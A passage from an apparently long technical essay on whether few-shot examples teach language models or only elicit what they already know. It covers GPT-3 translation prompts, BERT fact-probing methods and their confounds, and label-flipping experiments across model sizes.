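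The Babbage results give weaker support. The colon prompt beat ten examples in OpenAI's format on Curie, 33.3 to 27.9, but trailed them on Babbage, 23.5 to 25.1, so Reynolds and McDonell's statement that it did better is true only of Curie. The translator prompt beat the ten examples on Babbage by 1.4 points, but a gap that small is weak evidence when there is only one language pair and no estimate of the noise. A smaller model may also depend more on the exact wording of the prompt, as the erratic scores without examples in the GPT-3 paper suggest.

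### Blanks, underscores and more French

Reynolds and McDonell read the model's outputs for OpenAI's question prompt and found that the failures were often "catastrophic", meaning that the model did not attempt a translation. Sometimes it continued with another French sentence, and sometimes it produced blanks or underscores, like a worksheet for students to fill in. A worksheet is a sensible continuation of a line that begins with "Q:", but it scores close to zero in BLEU.

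An overall score doesn't distinguish a model that translates everything badly from one that translates well but only some of the time. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report results both with and without the items on which the model never attempted the task. They predicted that without those items, the scores with no examples and with 64 would be similar and perhaps equal. They did not carry out this analysis, which would have directly tested their thesis. If examples only help the model locate the task, they should reduce the number of non-attempts without changing the quality of the attempted translations. If the attempted translations also improved, the examples would be doing something more.

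### Why one example made things worse

With the colon prompt, a single example lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 18.0. If examples taught translation, even slightly, adding one should not lower the score. From the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell attributed the fall to "semantic contamination", in which the model treated the example's content as relevant to the new sentence, as if the two were consecutive parts of one story.

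Suppose the example is about fishing quotas and the new sentence is about a hospital. A person would see two unrelated exercises, but neighbouring sentences are related in most of the text GPT-3 was trained to predict. The model may therefore treat the two as connected and mention fish in its translation of the hospital sentence. Ten sentences on ten different subjects make such a connection much less plausible, which would explain why the score recovered. Reynolds and McDonell argue that when a prompt contains many instances of the same operation, the continuation is unlikely to be anything other than another instance.

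In OpenAI's format, a single example raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 24.1. The two results are compatible if an example both clarifies the task and introduces distracting content. OpenAI's question left so much unclear that the clarification outweighed the distraction, whereas the colon prompt left little to clarify. The fall on LAMBADA after one example may have a similar cause, though Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to recognise an unfamiliar pattern.

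This also partly answers nostalgebraist's question about the fiftieth sum. Reynolds and McDonell write that redundancy in a prompt generally helps. An example that adds nothing about the rule can still make the model less likely to stray from the task. Four-digit addition might be a case of this, but the translation results cannot show that it is.

### One language pair and ten examples

Reynolds and McDonell stopped at ten examples because limits on OpenAI's API kept them from running 64. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any Reynolds and McDonell obtained, so on the published figures, examples still gave the best translations.

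Reynolds and McDonell's runs also scored lower than OpenAI's where the two should have matched. With one example in OpenAI's format, Curie scored 24.1 against a published 31.4, and Babbage 21.8 against 31.6. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI may have changed the API, or that the original runs used settings they did not know. If scores with 64 examples had dropped by the same amounts, Curie would have scored 31.0, below the colon prompt's 33.3, and Babbage 26.6, level with the translator prompt. But the shortfall was not constant, and with no examples Babbage slightly exceeded the published score. Only a run with 64 examples under the same conditions as the new prompts could show whether those prompts outperform 64 examples.

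The experiment covers only French-to-English translation, the direction in which GPT-3 translates best, and only two mid-sized models, because of what Reynolds and McDonell describe as limited budget and time. They say that small format changes also improved most of the worst prompts without examples in the GPT-3 paper, particularly those for question answering, but they give scores only for translation. OpenAI's results make the claim about question answering plausible. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the full GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64, although the examples cannot have contained the answers to the test questions. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

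For translation, the case for task location was already strong before the experiment. Reynolds and McDonell added evidence that OpenAI had seriously underestimated its models' ability without examples, and that much of the apparent learning came from a poor starting prompt. Their results are weak evidence about the word puzzles, where the rule may be new to the model. Reynolds and McDonell also accept that examples can be the best way to specify a task, for instance when the answer needs an unusual format that is awkward to describe.

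### Models trained to follow instructions

Babbage and Curie were trained to continue text. The assistants that most people use in 2026 have also had instruction tuning, which targets the failures Reynolds and McDonell saw. An instruction-tuned model that receives a French sentence and a request for English should rarely reply with more French or a row of underscores, so examples are less necessary for clarifying the task.

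The 2021 results therefore suggest that, for familiar tasks, examples should help current models less than they helped GPT-3, and that one or two examples may still hurt performance by introducing irrelevant content. Examples should remain useful when they include something the instruction leaves out, such as a company's own scheme for sorting complaints. Examples that show only short final answers could also lead reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to cut that working short.

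These predictions come from an experiment on two older models, and testing them would take more care than OpenAI took in 2020. The prompt without examples would need a clear instruction and the same format as the prompt with examples. Failed attempts would have to be counted separately, and quality measured only on the rest. Without those controls, a gain from adding examples could again come from a badly worded request.

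## Facts drawn out of BERT by better-worded prompts

Facts are a strict test of the idea that better prompts reveal what a model already has, because no rewording of a question about Dante's birthplace contains the answer. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried to draw more facts out of BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank model from 2018, by changing only the prompts and keeping the same weights and test questions. The score rose from 31.1% to 48.6%. BERT therefore seems to have stored over 50% more facts than the first prompts revealed, although the methods that raised the score most also had access to a thousand solved examples for each type of fact.

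### One fact, one blank

Unlike the GPT models, BERT reads the text on both sides of a gap. Its pretraining hid random words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and adjusted the weights to make the hidden words more probable. Given a sentence with a blank, BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. BERT-base, the version used for most of the scores below, has 110 million parameters.

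Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned this format into a test called LAMA. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. For each relation they wrote one sentence pattern by hand. Putting Dante into the pattern for birthplaces gives

    Dante was born in ____

The test then ranks about 21,000 candidate words by the probability BERT gives them, and BERT gets credit for the fact only if "Florence" comes first. The part of LAMA that later work adopted has 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with up to 1,000 facts for each relation and 34,039 in all. Every answer is a single token, and the score is the average over the relations.

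BERT-base scored 31.1%, nine points more than the 22.0% scored by always giving the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject. Petroni and colleagues nevertheless argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know, since they found other patterns that worked better for some relations. In one of their examples, the larger version of BERT was asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. It ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the correct answer, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. All five are Italian cities, so the model could have come this close from the Italian-sounding name alone.

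### Mined sentences, odd words and fitted vectors

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, suspected that hand-written prompts did not match the wording from which BERT had learned its facts. If BERT had read that "the birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu", then "was born in" might be a poor prompt. For each relation, they collected subject-object pairs that were not in the test, searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a pair, and used the words between them as a candidate prompt. For sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris", where the words expressing the relation come before both names, they used a grammar parser to find the connecting phrase. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German in several ways and then back into English. They tried every candidate on the collected pairs and used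 the most accurate one for each relation in the test.

The best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's score to 34.1%. Some of the changes were tiny, such as replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt about players' positions, which gained 23.2 points on that relation. Combining the predictions of many prompts, with weights fitted to the new pairs, gave 39.6%. Jiang and colleagues also report that at least one of their prompts found the right answer for 52.6% of the facts, but that figure comes from trying around forty prompts per fact and selecting the successful one afterwards.

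In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) let a program choose the prompt's words, so the result need not be a sentence that anyone would write. For each relation, the program starts with the subject, a few placeholder tokens and the blank. It takes one placeholder at a time and uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to estimate which vocabulary words would most raise the probability of the correct answers. It runs the model with the most promising words, keeps the best and repeats. After each round it checks the prompt on facts it has set aside, and it returns the prompt that did best on them. The search had up to 1,000 facts with known answers per relation, 800 for choosing words and 200 for checking.

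AutoPrompt's prompts are barely English. The hand-written pattern for musical genre was "x plays y music", and one of AutoPrompt's versions, with the jazz musician Hall Overton's name filled in, reads "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____". AutoPrompt's prompts scored 42.2% on the common version of the test. Shin and colleagues had reported 42.9% for the same prompts, and a small difference in the list of candidate words probably explains the gap.

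Zhong and colleagues, who ran the random-weights control described earlier, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words at all. BERT-base converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it. Their method, OptiPrompt, feeds in vectors that need not correspond to any token and adjusts their numbers directly. With N training facts for a relation, it looks for the vectors v_1 to v_m that minimise

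    −(1/N) Σ log P(blank = object | subject, v_1, ..., v_m)

so the loss falls as BERT gives the correct objects higher probabilities. The weights stay fixed throughout, unlike those of the small models that researchers tuned with prompts until they beat GPT-3. The most successful version starts from the hand-written prompt. For citizenship, the two vectors begin as BERT's own vectors for "is" and "citizen", and the search then moves them. OptiPrompt reached 48.6%, 17.5 points above the prompts that Petroni and colleagues wrote. Nobody can read the final prompts, though, and five free vectors amount to 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation, which makes the method a close relative of the light training that evaluators use to reveal ability.

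### What a prompt can learn from 800 facts

The argument that the rising scores reflect elicitation assumes that the facts used in the search give no help with the facts in the test. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues found that this assumption fails because answers repeat. In their data, French is the answer for 60% of the native-language facts, and Antarctica for 72% of the continent facts. A search can therefore score well on native language by finding any input that makes BERT output "French", without using any information BERT has about the people.

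Subjects' names contain a second kind of clue. Zhong and colleagues fitted a simple word-counting classifier to the training facts, without using a language model. It learned that organisations with "football" in their name tend to be members of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It got 24.6% of the test facts right across all relations.

The random-weights control shows that searched prompts pick up such regularities in practice. On the copy of BERT with random weights, OptiPrompt averaged about 16.6% over the 41 relations. It scored 60.1% on native language and 72.3% on continents, almost entirely by finding vectors that produce the most common answer. On capital cities, where answers rarely repeat, it scored zero.

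AutoPrompt scored zero everywhere on the copy of BERT with random weights, but this does not show that its prompts carry no information from the training data. The search for words may be too hard with random weights. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the office a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", and BERT completed it with "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and training answers from the prompts, but that rule still allowed "consecrated".

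Zhong and colleagues then divided the test facts into easy and hard. They counted a fact as easy if the word-counting classifier got it right, or if a randomly reset BERT did so after fine-tuning on the training facts. The table gives BERT-base's scores in percent, with a separate column for the two relations about capital cities.

| Prompts | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts | Capitals |
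|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 68.0 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 59.6 |

Most of the improvement is on the easy facts, where AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts, compared with only 2.4 on the hard ones. On capitals, where there is no common answer to exploit, every search method did worse than the hand-written prompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that a search has trouble finding them.

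Two relations show what these averages combine. The first is players' positions, where changing "in" to "at" in the prompt gained 23.2 points. About 42% of the players in the test are midfielders. With the mined and paraphrased prompts, BERT got 56.7% of the midfielders right and 0.2% of the other players. With AutoPrompt, it got every midfielder right and nobody else. BERT seems to have had almost no knowledge of where these people played, and the better wording mostly led it to answer "midfielder" rather than revealing knowledge that awkward wording had concealed.

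For citizenship, by contrast, the hand-written pattern, "x is ____ citizen", scored zero because the blank calls for an adjective, while the correct answers are country names. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT filled the blank with "Danish". With "x is a citizen of ____", it predicted "Sweden", which is also wrong but is a country. The second wording scored 41.5% across the relation and 31.9% on the hard facts. BERT had an ability that the first prompt failed to elicit, though some of it may consist of guessing a nationality from a name.

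### Typical answers

Hand-written prompts are open to a similar criticism. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which each possible answer to a relation comes up equally often. With these prompts, BERT-large, a version with about three times as many parameters, scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new test. BERT's answers hardly adapted to the new test. The five it gave most often for each relation made up 52% of its predictions there, though the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions.

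Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject correlated strongly with its predictions with it. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a set of likely answers and the subject shifts the choice a little.

Part of the drop from 30.4% to 16.5% may instead come from rarer answers. Giving every answer equal weight brings in more rarely mentioned places and people, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT does better on answers that occur often in its training text. A model that did store facts, but stored the common ones better, would also lose points on the new test.

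Cao and colleagues go further than Zhong and colleagues in criticizing searched prompts. They compared BERT's answers to a prompt with no subject against the distribution of correct answers in LAMA, and found that prompts scored higher when the two matched more closely. The best prompt for a person's place of work was "x was born in y", which raised the score from 11.0% to 40.3%. They argue that better prompts fit the test's answers and do not retrieve facts any better. The work example supports them, but their measure cannot always separate the two explanations. A prompt that makes BERT answer with countries instead of adjectives also moves its guesses closer to the correct answers, and that is a legitimate improvement. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of this research, attributes the gains either to prompts that more closely resemble the pretraining text or to overfitting.

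In the same paper, Cao and colleagues tested demonstrations by putting ten solved examples before each question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about Steve Jobs. None of the examples contained the answer. BERT-large's score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. To see why, they checked where the correct answer ranked among words of its own type, such as cities. That rank improved for 33% of the questions, stayed the same for 35% and got worse for 31%, which is about what chance would produce. The examples taught BERT that the answer should be a city but didn't help it choose which one. This is a nearly pure case of task recognition, and it fits GPT-3's modest gains on trivia questions.

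### How much BERT already had

One inexact way to estimate how much of the 17.5-point gain came from stored knowledge is to subtract OptiPrompt's score on the random copy. Taking 16.6 from 48.6 leaves 32.0, less than a point above the 31.1 of the hand-written prompts, which need no correction because nobody tuned them. This almost certainly subtracts too much, since BERT may know that a particular player is a midfielder even if a guesser would also get it right.

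The other is to count only the hard facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on them, and they make up 69% of the test, so they account for about six of the 17.5 points. For AutoPrompt the same calculation gives less than two points out of 11. These figures are rough, partly because the scores are averages over relations of unequal size. Zhong and colleagues concede that some hard facts may still be predictable from the training data in ways their classifiers missed, which would make the figures too high. The figures also leave out the gains on the easy facts, some of which must be real.

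Probably about a third of OptiPrompt's gain, therefore, consists of facts that BERT had stored and the original prompts failed to bring out. Most of the rest is probably a mixture of learned answer patterns and facts that BERT knew, in proportions that these experiments can't determine. BERT did hold more facts than its first score suggested, but a score from a searched prompt is no longer a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because some of the correct answers come from the search.

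### Facts that current models store but fail to state

Larger models have the same problem in a milder form. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, on facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The correct answer was the model's first choice 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time. Asked for the capital of Washington state, for example, a model might answer "Seattle" while giving "Olympia" a high probability. The paper attributes the gap to knowledge that the model stores but does not express.

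The BERT experiments are a reason for caution, because a model that puts the right answer in its top five may have learned the fact or only what kind of answer to expect. In LAMA, naming the five most common answers for each relation, without reading the subject, covers 48% of the facts. The figure will differ on other tests.

*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal values ranks correct answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its visible outputs. In all three language models tested, scoring answers from internal values revealed more knowledge than scoring them from outputs, by 40% on average in relative terms. If researchers fit the internal function to labelled answers, it needs the same controls as any classifier trained on a model's internal values.

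In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models without fitting anything. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote several questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to at least one prompt were correct. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the article. Two kept the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four.

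By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both among the strongest models when the study appeared, encode 95 to 98% of the facts but cannot recall 25 to 33% of them when they answer immediately. Letting the models reason first recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that they encode but do not know directly. Since the weights stay the same and no prompt search used the answers, the prompts cannot have introduced the regularities that misled researchers about BERT.

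The definitions make the gap look larger than it is. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each prompt, it would encode 96% of the facts and know only 41%, even if the article made no difference. Real answers to questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller, but some must remain.

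The opening of the article may also help a model work out the answer without having stored it. Cao and colleagues found that a paragraph about the subject helped BERT even after they had removed the answer from it, mainly when BERT could reconstruct the missing word from the rest of the paragraph. Calderon and colleagues guard against this by selecting facts whose answers should not be guessable from the preceding text, and by measuring encoding with reasoning switched off. Smaller models also fail these prompts more often, so the text does not simply give the answers away, although a larger model may be better at inferring them.

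Their comparisons between kinds of questions are less sensitive to these problems. Frontier models encode obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeds 25 points. Models are also worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but equally good at picking the correct answer from a multiple-choice list. Something about the reversed question must therefore stop them from producing an answer they can recognise. Reasoning before answering helps most with obscure facts and reversed questions, where recall is weakest.

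## Examples with wrong or invented labels, at different model sizes

If examples only tell a model which familiar task to perform, it should hardly matter whether their answers are right. Classification tasks make this easy to test, because each answer is one of a few labels and researchers can swap one for another. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested prompts with random, reversed or meaningless labels. Wrong labels had little effect on small models, while large models often followed whatever labels the prompt contained. Model size has therefore become part of the dispute over what examples do.

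### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. They compared prompts with no examples, 16 correctly labelled examples, and 16 randomly labelled examples. The 26 test sets included tasks such as detecting hateful tweets, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and answering multiple-choice questions.

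Each model labeled the text by two methods. The direct method picks the label that the model gives the highest probability after the text. The channel method picks the label after which the model gives the text the highest probability.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models generally did clearly better with correctly labelled examples than with none, so most of the benefit of examples did not depend on correct labels.

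When a task has two labels, random labeling leaves about eight of the 16 examples correct, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks, its performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

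They then changed the examples in other ways to see where the benefit came from. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. With the direct method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points, so it helps a model to see which answers are available. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. Evidently the examples showed the models the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, and the models had already learned in pretraining how to match a text to its label. Scores also barely improved beyond eight examples, which makes sense if the examples convey something as simple as a layout.

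Some losses were much larger than the averages, however. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial news sentences. Even with correct labels, several models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many of the test sets, so wrong labels could do little to lower their scores. Min and colleagues therefore give those results less weight. They tested GPT-3 on only six of the 26 sets.

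### Tasks on which wrong labels do harm

Three months later, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averaging had hidden how much the labels matter. On a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points between prompts with all correct labels and prompts with all wrong ones.

To measure this more systematically, they varied the percentage of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

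    accuracy = b0 + b1 × (percentage of correct labels)

They call the slope b1 the sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 over 17 classification sets in their own set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower the score by about 31 points. On individual sets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On most of the sets with low sensitivity, the models did poorly even with correct labels, which supports the worry about averages.

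Their other measure is closer to the question of elicitation. It takes the benefit of correctly labelled examples over no examples and asks what share of it disappears when the labels are random:

    label effect = (correct − random) / (correct − none)

If a model scored 50% with no examples, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, the label effect would be one third of the total gain. The other two thirds would come from things that random labels leave intact, such as the layout. The measure probably overstates what correct labels contribute, because random labels can mislead a model as well as fail to inform it.

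The 80-point difference may come from a change in which label is most common in the prompt. If nine posts in ten are harmless, reversing every label produces a prompt in which nine in ten are labeled hate speech. A model that merely repeats the most common label would then fall from 90% to 10% accuracy, regardless of the posts' content. Yoo and colleagues accept that shifts of this kind may explain some of the sensitivity. When they put equal numbers of each label into prompts for the unbalanced test sets, the average sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

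Some of the disagreement is due to differences in method. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for some of their main comparisons, makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. A longer description of the task in the prompt has the same effect. The effect of the description fits the idea of task recognition, since the model needs less from the examples once the description has identified the task.

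Yoo and colleagues also compared five models with between 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters. Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about six billion parameters and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept rising. One might have expected wrong labels to affect larger models less, since they have more knowledge to fall back on.

### Meaningless labels

Random labels show how well a model does when the pairs give no information about which label fits which text. To test whether a model can learn from informative pairs, Pan and colleagues added a condition with abstract labels. These prompts name neither the task nor its categories, so a model can connect the texts to the labels only through task learning.

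An abstract prompt is just a list of texts, each followed by something like "Label: 1". Pan and colleagues reassigned the labels for every test item because even bare numbers can carry hints, for example if a model associates "0" with negative sentiment. The third condition, ordinary prompts with correct labels, allows both recognition and learning.

They ran all three conditions on 16 test sets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. The models were four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and two families from Meta, LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 examples, and each condition used three wordings.

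With eight randomly labelled examples, which test recognition alone, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, and the OPT model of the same size about 5 points. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only 150 items from each test set, but a 10-point lead across 16 sets is far more than chance would produce. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples.

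With abstract labels, small models mostly scored lower than with random labels, and more examples hardly helped. Among large models, scores rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with correct, meaningful ones, although nothing in the prompt named the task. The largest LLaMA model also improved but did not reach its score with meaningful labels. The gains were smaller for classifying the relation between two sentences than for classifying sentiment, which suggests that models depend more on familiar wording when the task is hard.

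Pan and colleagues found that small models given eight examples did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, as Min and colleagues had found. The gap between correct and random labels widened with larger models and with more examples in the prompt. This doesn't quite agree with Yoo and colleagues, who saw the effect of correct labels level off at six billion parameters. The number of examples may explain the difference, since Yoo and colleagues used at most 16 and Pan and colleagues used 32 in their main comparison of model sizes.

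The evidence that task learning grows with model size is stronger than the evidence that task recognition stays flat. Scores with random labels measure recognition alone only if the model ignores how texts and labels are paired. The results with abstract labels show that large models use the pairing, so random labels probably mislead them more than they mislead small models. Large models may be better at recognising tasks but lose the gain by following wrong labels, which would also produce flat scores.

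### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues went further and gave models examples that contradicted what the models had already learned. They swapped the two labels in every example, so positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the labels' ordinary meanings, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero.

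Swapping all the labels is a strong test of pure recognition. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, so the swap keeps the texts and the number of each label the same and changes only which label goes with which text. A model that relied on recognition alone should therefore answer as it did before the swap.

Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels, and their accuracy fell only a little. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels on more than three quarters of the items. Task recognition alone cannot produce a score that far below 50%. The original GPT-3 models never scored much below chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that overriding what a model already knows is an ability that emerges with scale.

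The evidence for the effect of scale is less clear than that conclusion suggests. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and the model was trained differently from the original GPT-3. Google's PaLM models allow a clearer comparison because they were trained on the same data at three sizes: 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. When every label was reversed, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%.

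Pan and colleagues found that the largest version of the original GPT-3 could learn abstract labels from examples. This is compatible with its failure on reversed labels, because learning that "1" means positive only requires a model to attach a new name to an idea it has, whereas learning that "negative" means positive also requires it to disregard a strong association. In Wei and colleagues' tests, models almost always did better with unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" than with reversed ones. A model's failure on reversed labels is therefore weak evidence that it cannot learn from examples.

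Instruction tuning illustrates this best. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on written requests. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. But when every label was reversed, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance, although PaLM had. The tuning had improved the models' ability to learn from the example pairs, but it had also made them more inclined to trust the ordinary meaning of a word.

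Open models show a similar preference. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, on tasks where they beat guessing. A model that learned the task entirely from the prompt should do equally well with either assignment of the two labels.

The models in these label experiments date from 2019 to 2024, so any conclusion about the systems of 2025 and 2026 is an inference. Current assistants have had far more instruction tuning than Flan-PaLM. If the same pattern holds, they should learn invented labels easily but tend not to follow reversed ones unless the prompt states the reversal explicitly. Models that reason before answering might notice the reversal and mention it in their working. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed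 reversed labels readily, so the type of tuning evidently matters. The 2026 tests described earlier, *CL-bench* and *Beyond Prediction*, avoid the conflict with familiar words by using invented material or rules fixed in advance.

### Competition during pretraining

The experiments above compare finished models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, studied how the two abilities develop during pretraining. They used open models whose developers had released checkpoints, copies saved at different stages. They tested 16 checkpoints and the final version of each model on 16 test sets, using random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning.

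Often one score rose while the other fell. Wang and colleagues call this competition, and count it whenever the two scores move in opposite directions between checkpoints by more than one point each. Its intensity is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain:

    intensity = |change in the score that fell| / |change in the score that rose|

For example, if recognition improved by four points while learning dropped by two, the intensity would be 0.5. All the models showed some competition, and some showed it in more than half of the intervals. Two scores that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so only the models with higher rates show a tendency for one ability to improve as the other declines.

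Models with less intense competition on average tended to do better with ordinary examples by the end of training, with a correlation of −0.591. Wang and colleagues list eleven models, and even if the correlation covers all of them, it falls just short of the size needed for significance at the 5% level, about 0.60. They also mention two exceptions.

Wang and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training set-up, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Competition between the two abilities began earlier in the larger models but was less intense on average, with one exception at one billion. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room to keep the two abilities separate. If so, part of the improvement with size comes from less interference between abilities that smaller models also have, rather than from a new ability.

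Checkpoints also reveal abilities that a finished model has partly lost. Recognition and learning usually peaked at different times, so Wang and colleagues took the best checkpoint for each and combined their predictions, counting the better performer's more heavily. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice their combined parameters. The gain came from existing weights, although the method runs two models instead of one.

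### How much examples helped GPT-3 at each size

In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of examples on the task of removing stray symbols from a word. The curves are steeper for larger models, which they interpret as an improved ability to learn a task from the prompt. In another graph, which averages 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rise steadily with model size, and scores with several examples rise faster. They suggest that larger models may be better "meta-learners", though they caution that the average is not a rigorous benchmark.

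The table gives each model's score with several examples minus its score with none, for three tasks. The scores come from the results Brown and colleagues published for all eight models. The translation figures are in BLEU, and the others are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Parameters | WebQuestions | Romanian to English | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.7 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| 350 million | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.7 |
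| 760 million | 11.6 | 22.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.0 | 26.1 | 12.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.9 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 20.0 | 26.5 | 12.9 |
| 13 billion | 25.3 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 175 billion | 27.1 | 19.6 | 6.9 |

Only WebQuestions fits the claim neatly. Its gap grows with each increase in model size, from 3.7 points to 27.1. On Romanian, the gap is about the same at 350 million parameters as at 175 billion. In between, it swings by almost 10 points between neighbouring sizes, mostly because the scores without examples are erratic. On TriviaQA, the gap reaches 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters and then falls to 6.9, because the largest model answers trivia questions nearly as well without examples.

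The effect of examples varies just as much on other tasks. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, examples change the score by less than a point at every model size. On LAMBADA, they hurt the smallest models and help the largest. The average over 42 benchmarks combines patterns as different as these.

### Whether growth with size counts against elicitation

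One can reasonably argue that a growing gap refutes the elicitation view. A larger model knows more tasks and should be better at working out what a plain request means, so if examples only identified the task, it would need them less and the gap should shrink. On WebQuestions the gap instead grows sevenfold. The label experiments seem to explain why, since Pan and colleagues found that the part of performance that grew with model size was the part that depends on how texts and labels are paired.

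The argument overlooks the fact that a larger model also has more for the examples to bring out. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share A of the questions. Without examples it gives an acceptable answer to a fraction q of those, and with examples to a larger fraction r. Then

    gap = (r − q) × A

If r and q stay the same and A grows with model size, the gap grows in proportion to A, even though the model learns nothing from the examples at any size.

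The WebQuestions results are very similar. Examples multiply the smallest model's score by 3.1 and the largest model's by 2.9, and the factor for the sizes in between ranges from 2.9 to 4.2. The absolute gap between scores with and without examples grows with model size, while the relative benefit hardly changes. Since the examples cannot supply the answers, the gap probably grows because larger models have stored more facts, which the examples bring out by showing what form the answers should take.

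The TriviaQA results fit what the elicitation view predicts for a task that is easy to recognise. The largest model gets 90% of its few-shot score without any examples, compared with 73% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which leaves less for the examples to elicit. Translation is harder to use as evidence on either side, because a better-worded prompt can remove the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, as it nearly did for one of the models Reynolds and McDonell tested.

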